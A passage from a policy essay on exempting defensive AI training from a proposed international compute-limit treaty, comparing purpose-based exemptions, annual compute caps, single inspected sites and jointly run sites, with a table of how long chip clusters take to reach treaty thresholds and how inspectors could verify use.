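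An exemption defined only by purpose would repeat the BWC's approach. The government's lawyers would write a secret memorandum explaining why the model was defensive, and training would begin. The team could later use a hundred times as much computation by expanding the memorandum, because the exemption would set no limit on scale.

Adding a **compute cap** would give other governments a specific limit to cite. If the cap for exempt work were 5 × 10^24 FLOP a year, the government could train its model once and would then have to stop. On its own, however, the cap would be little better than a promise, because outsiders would not know how much compute the state had used. It would be much stronger in a treaty that already required monitoring of every large cluster.

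Limiting exempt research to **one declared and inspected site** would follow the CWC's model of a single small-scale facility for Schedule 1 chemicals. Inspectors could count the chips, read the training records and ask, for example, why a scanner meant for hospitals was being trained on foreign weapons systems. If another state suspected a second site, it could request a challenge inspection, which the MIRI draft copies from the CWC. No CWC member had used that power by 2025, so negotiators should not count on governments using it more readily against an AI rival.

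A **jointly run site** would do the most to reduce suspicion. Miotti would have an international agency do similar work, researching very powerful AI to learn how to control it. A joint site would suit safety research better than cyber defence, since every partner wants models that follow instructions. A cyber-defence model would list unknown flaws in software that the partners use, and any partner could keep the list for an attack. The government might also refuse to show its power station software to a rival's engineers. The partners could limit the site to widely used public software and report each flaw to whoever maintains it, but that would meet only part of the original request.

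They would also need a way to settle disagreements. The MIRI draft gives power to a council that starts with only the United States and China and acts by consensus, so it could easily deadlock. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a sister version from If Anyone Builds It, models its governing bodies on the OPCW's and has a 15-member council that decides most questions by majority. A majority could approve a defensive training run over a rival's objection, though a great power that lost such a vote might leave the treaty.

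### How much computation an exempt site could use

The declared site is the most promising national option, but limiting each state to one site would leave a very large gap. The table shows how long different numbers of chips would take to reach three amounts of computation. It assumes that each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of an H100's rated speed at a common level of precision.

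| Number of chips | 10^22 FLOP (monitoring begins) | 10^24 FLOP (ban begins) | 5 × 10^24 FLOP (the request) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | 25 years |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 145 days |
| 16,000 | 26 minutes | 43 hours | 9 days |

Sixteen chips together perform 6.4 × 10^15 operations a second, so they would need about five years to reach 10^24 operations. Scher and colleagues estimate two years because they assume less precise arithmetic and chips that spend less time idle. On either estimate, breaking the ban with 16 chips would be impractical. An exempt site with 16,000 chips could break it in under two days.

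That site would finish the government's cyber-defence model in nine days. If the treaty limited only the number of sites, the site could then train about 39 more models of the same size before the year ended. Alternatively, it could spend the whole year on a single run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP, 200 times the ban's threshold. An inspector who counted the sites and chips in January and December would get the same numbers both times and report no violation.

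The cap therefore has to apply to the computation a site uses. The CWC's negotiators faced a similar problem and set an annual limit on acquiring Schedule 1 chemicals as well as a limit on holding them. An AI treaty would need a limit for each run and another for each year. It would also have to add up the computation from successive runs on the same weights, because a state could otherwise split one large run into smaller runs that each fall under the limit.

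Inspectors could use the number of chips and the hours they ran to calculate the most computation a site might have done. The MIRI draft would let them measure power use, require operators to declare what the chips were doing, and rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results matched. These checks would be simpler if the site were used only for exempt training. If it also ran models for hospitals, the operator could try to pass off extra training as hospital work.

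Even an accurate meter at the exempt site would miss training done elsewhere. A hidden site with 1,000 chips would reach the banned amount of training computation in a month, and Scher and colleagues are not sure anyone could find a site that size. The 16-chip allowance applies per cluster, not per state, so a thousand small clusters could lawfully contain as many chips as the exempt site. The draft forbids owners to network these clusters into larger ones or use them for prohibited training, which is one reason it also restricts research into training across many small sites.

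A government could still train a model for attack within the cap and call it defensive. Negotiators would have to set the cap low enough for other states to accept that possibility, but high enough for the exemption to be worth having. If no cap met both conditions, they would have to choose between a joint site and no exemption.
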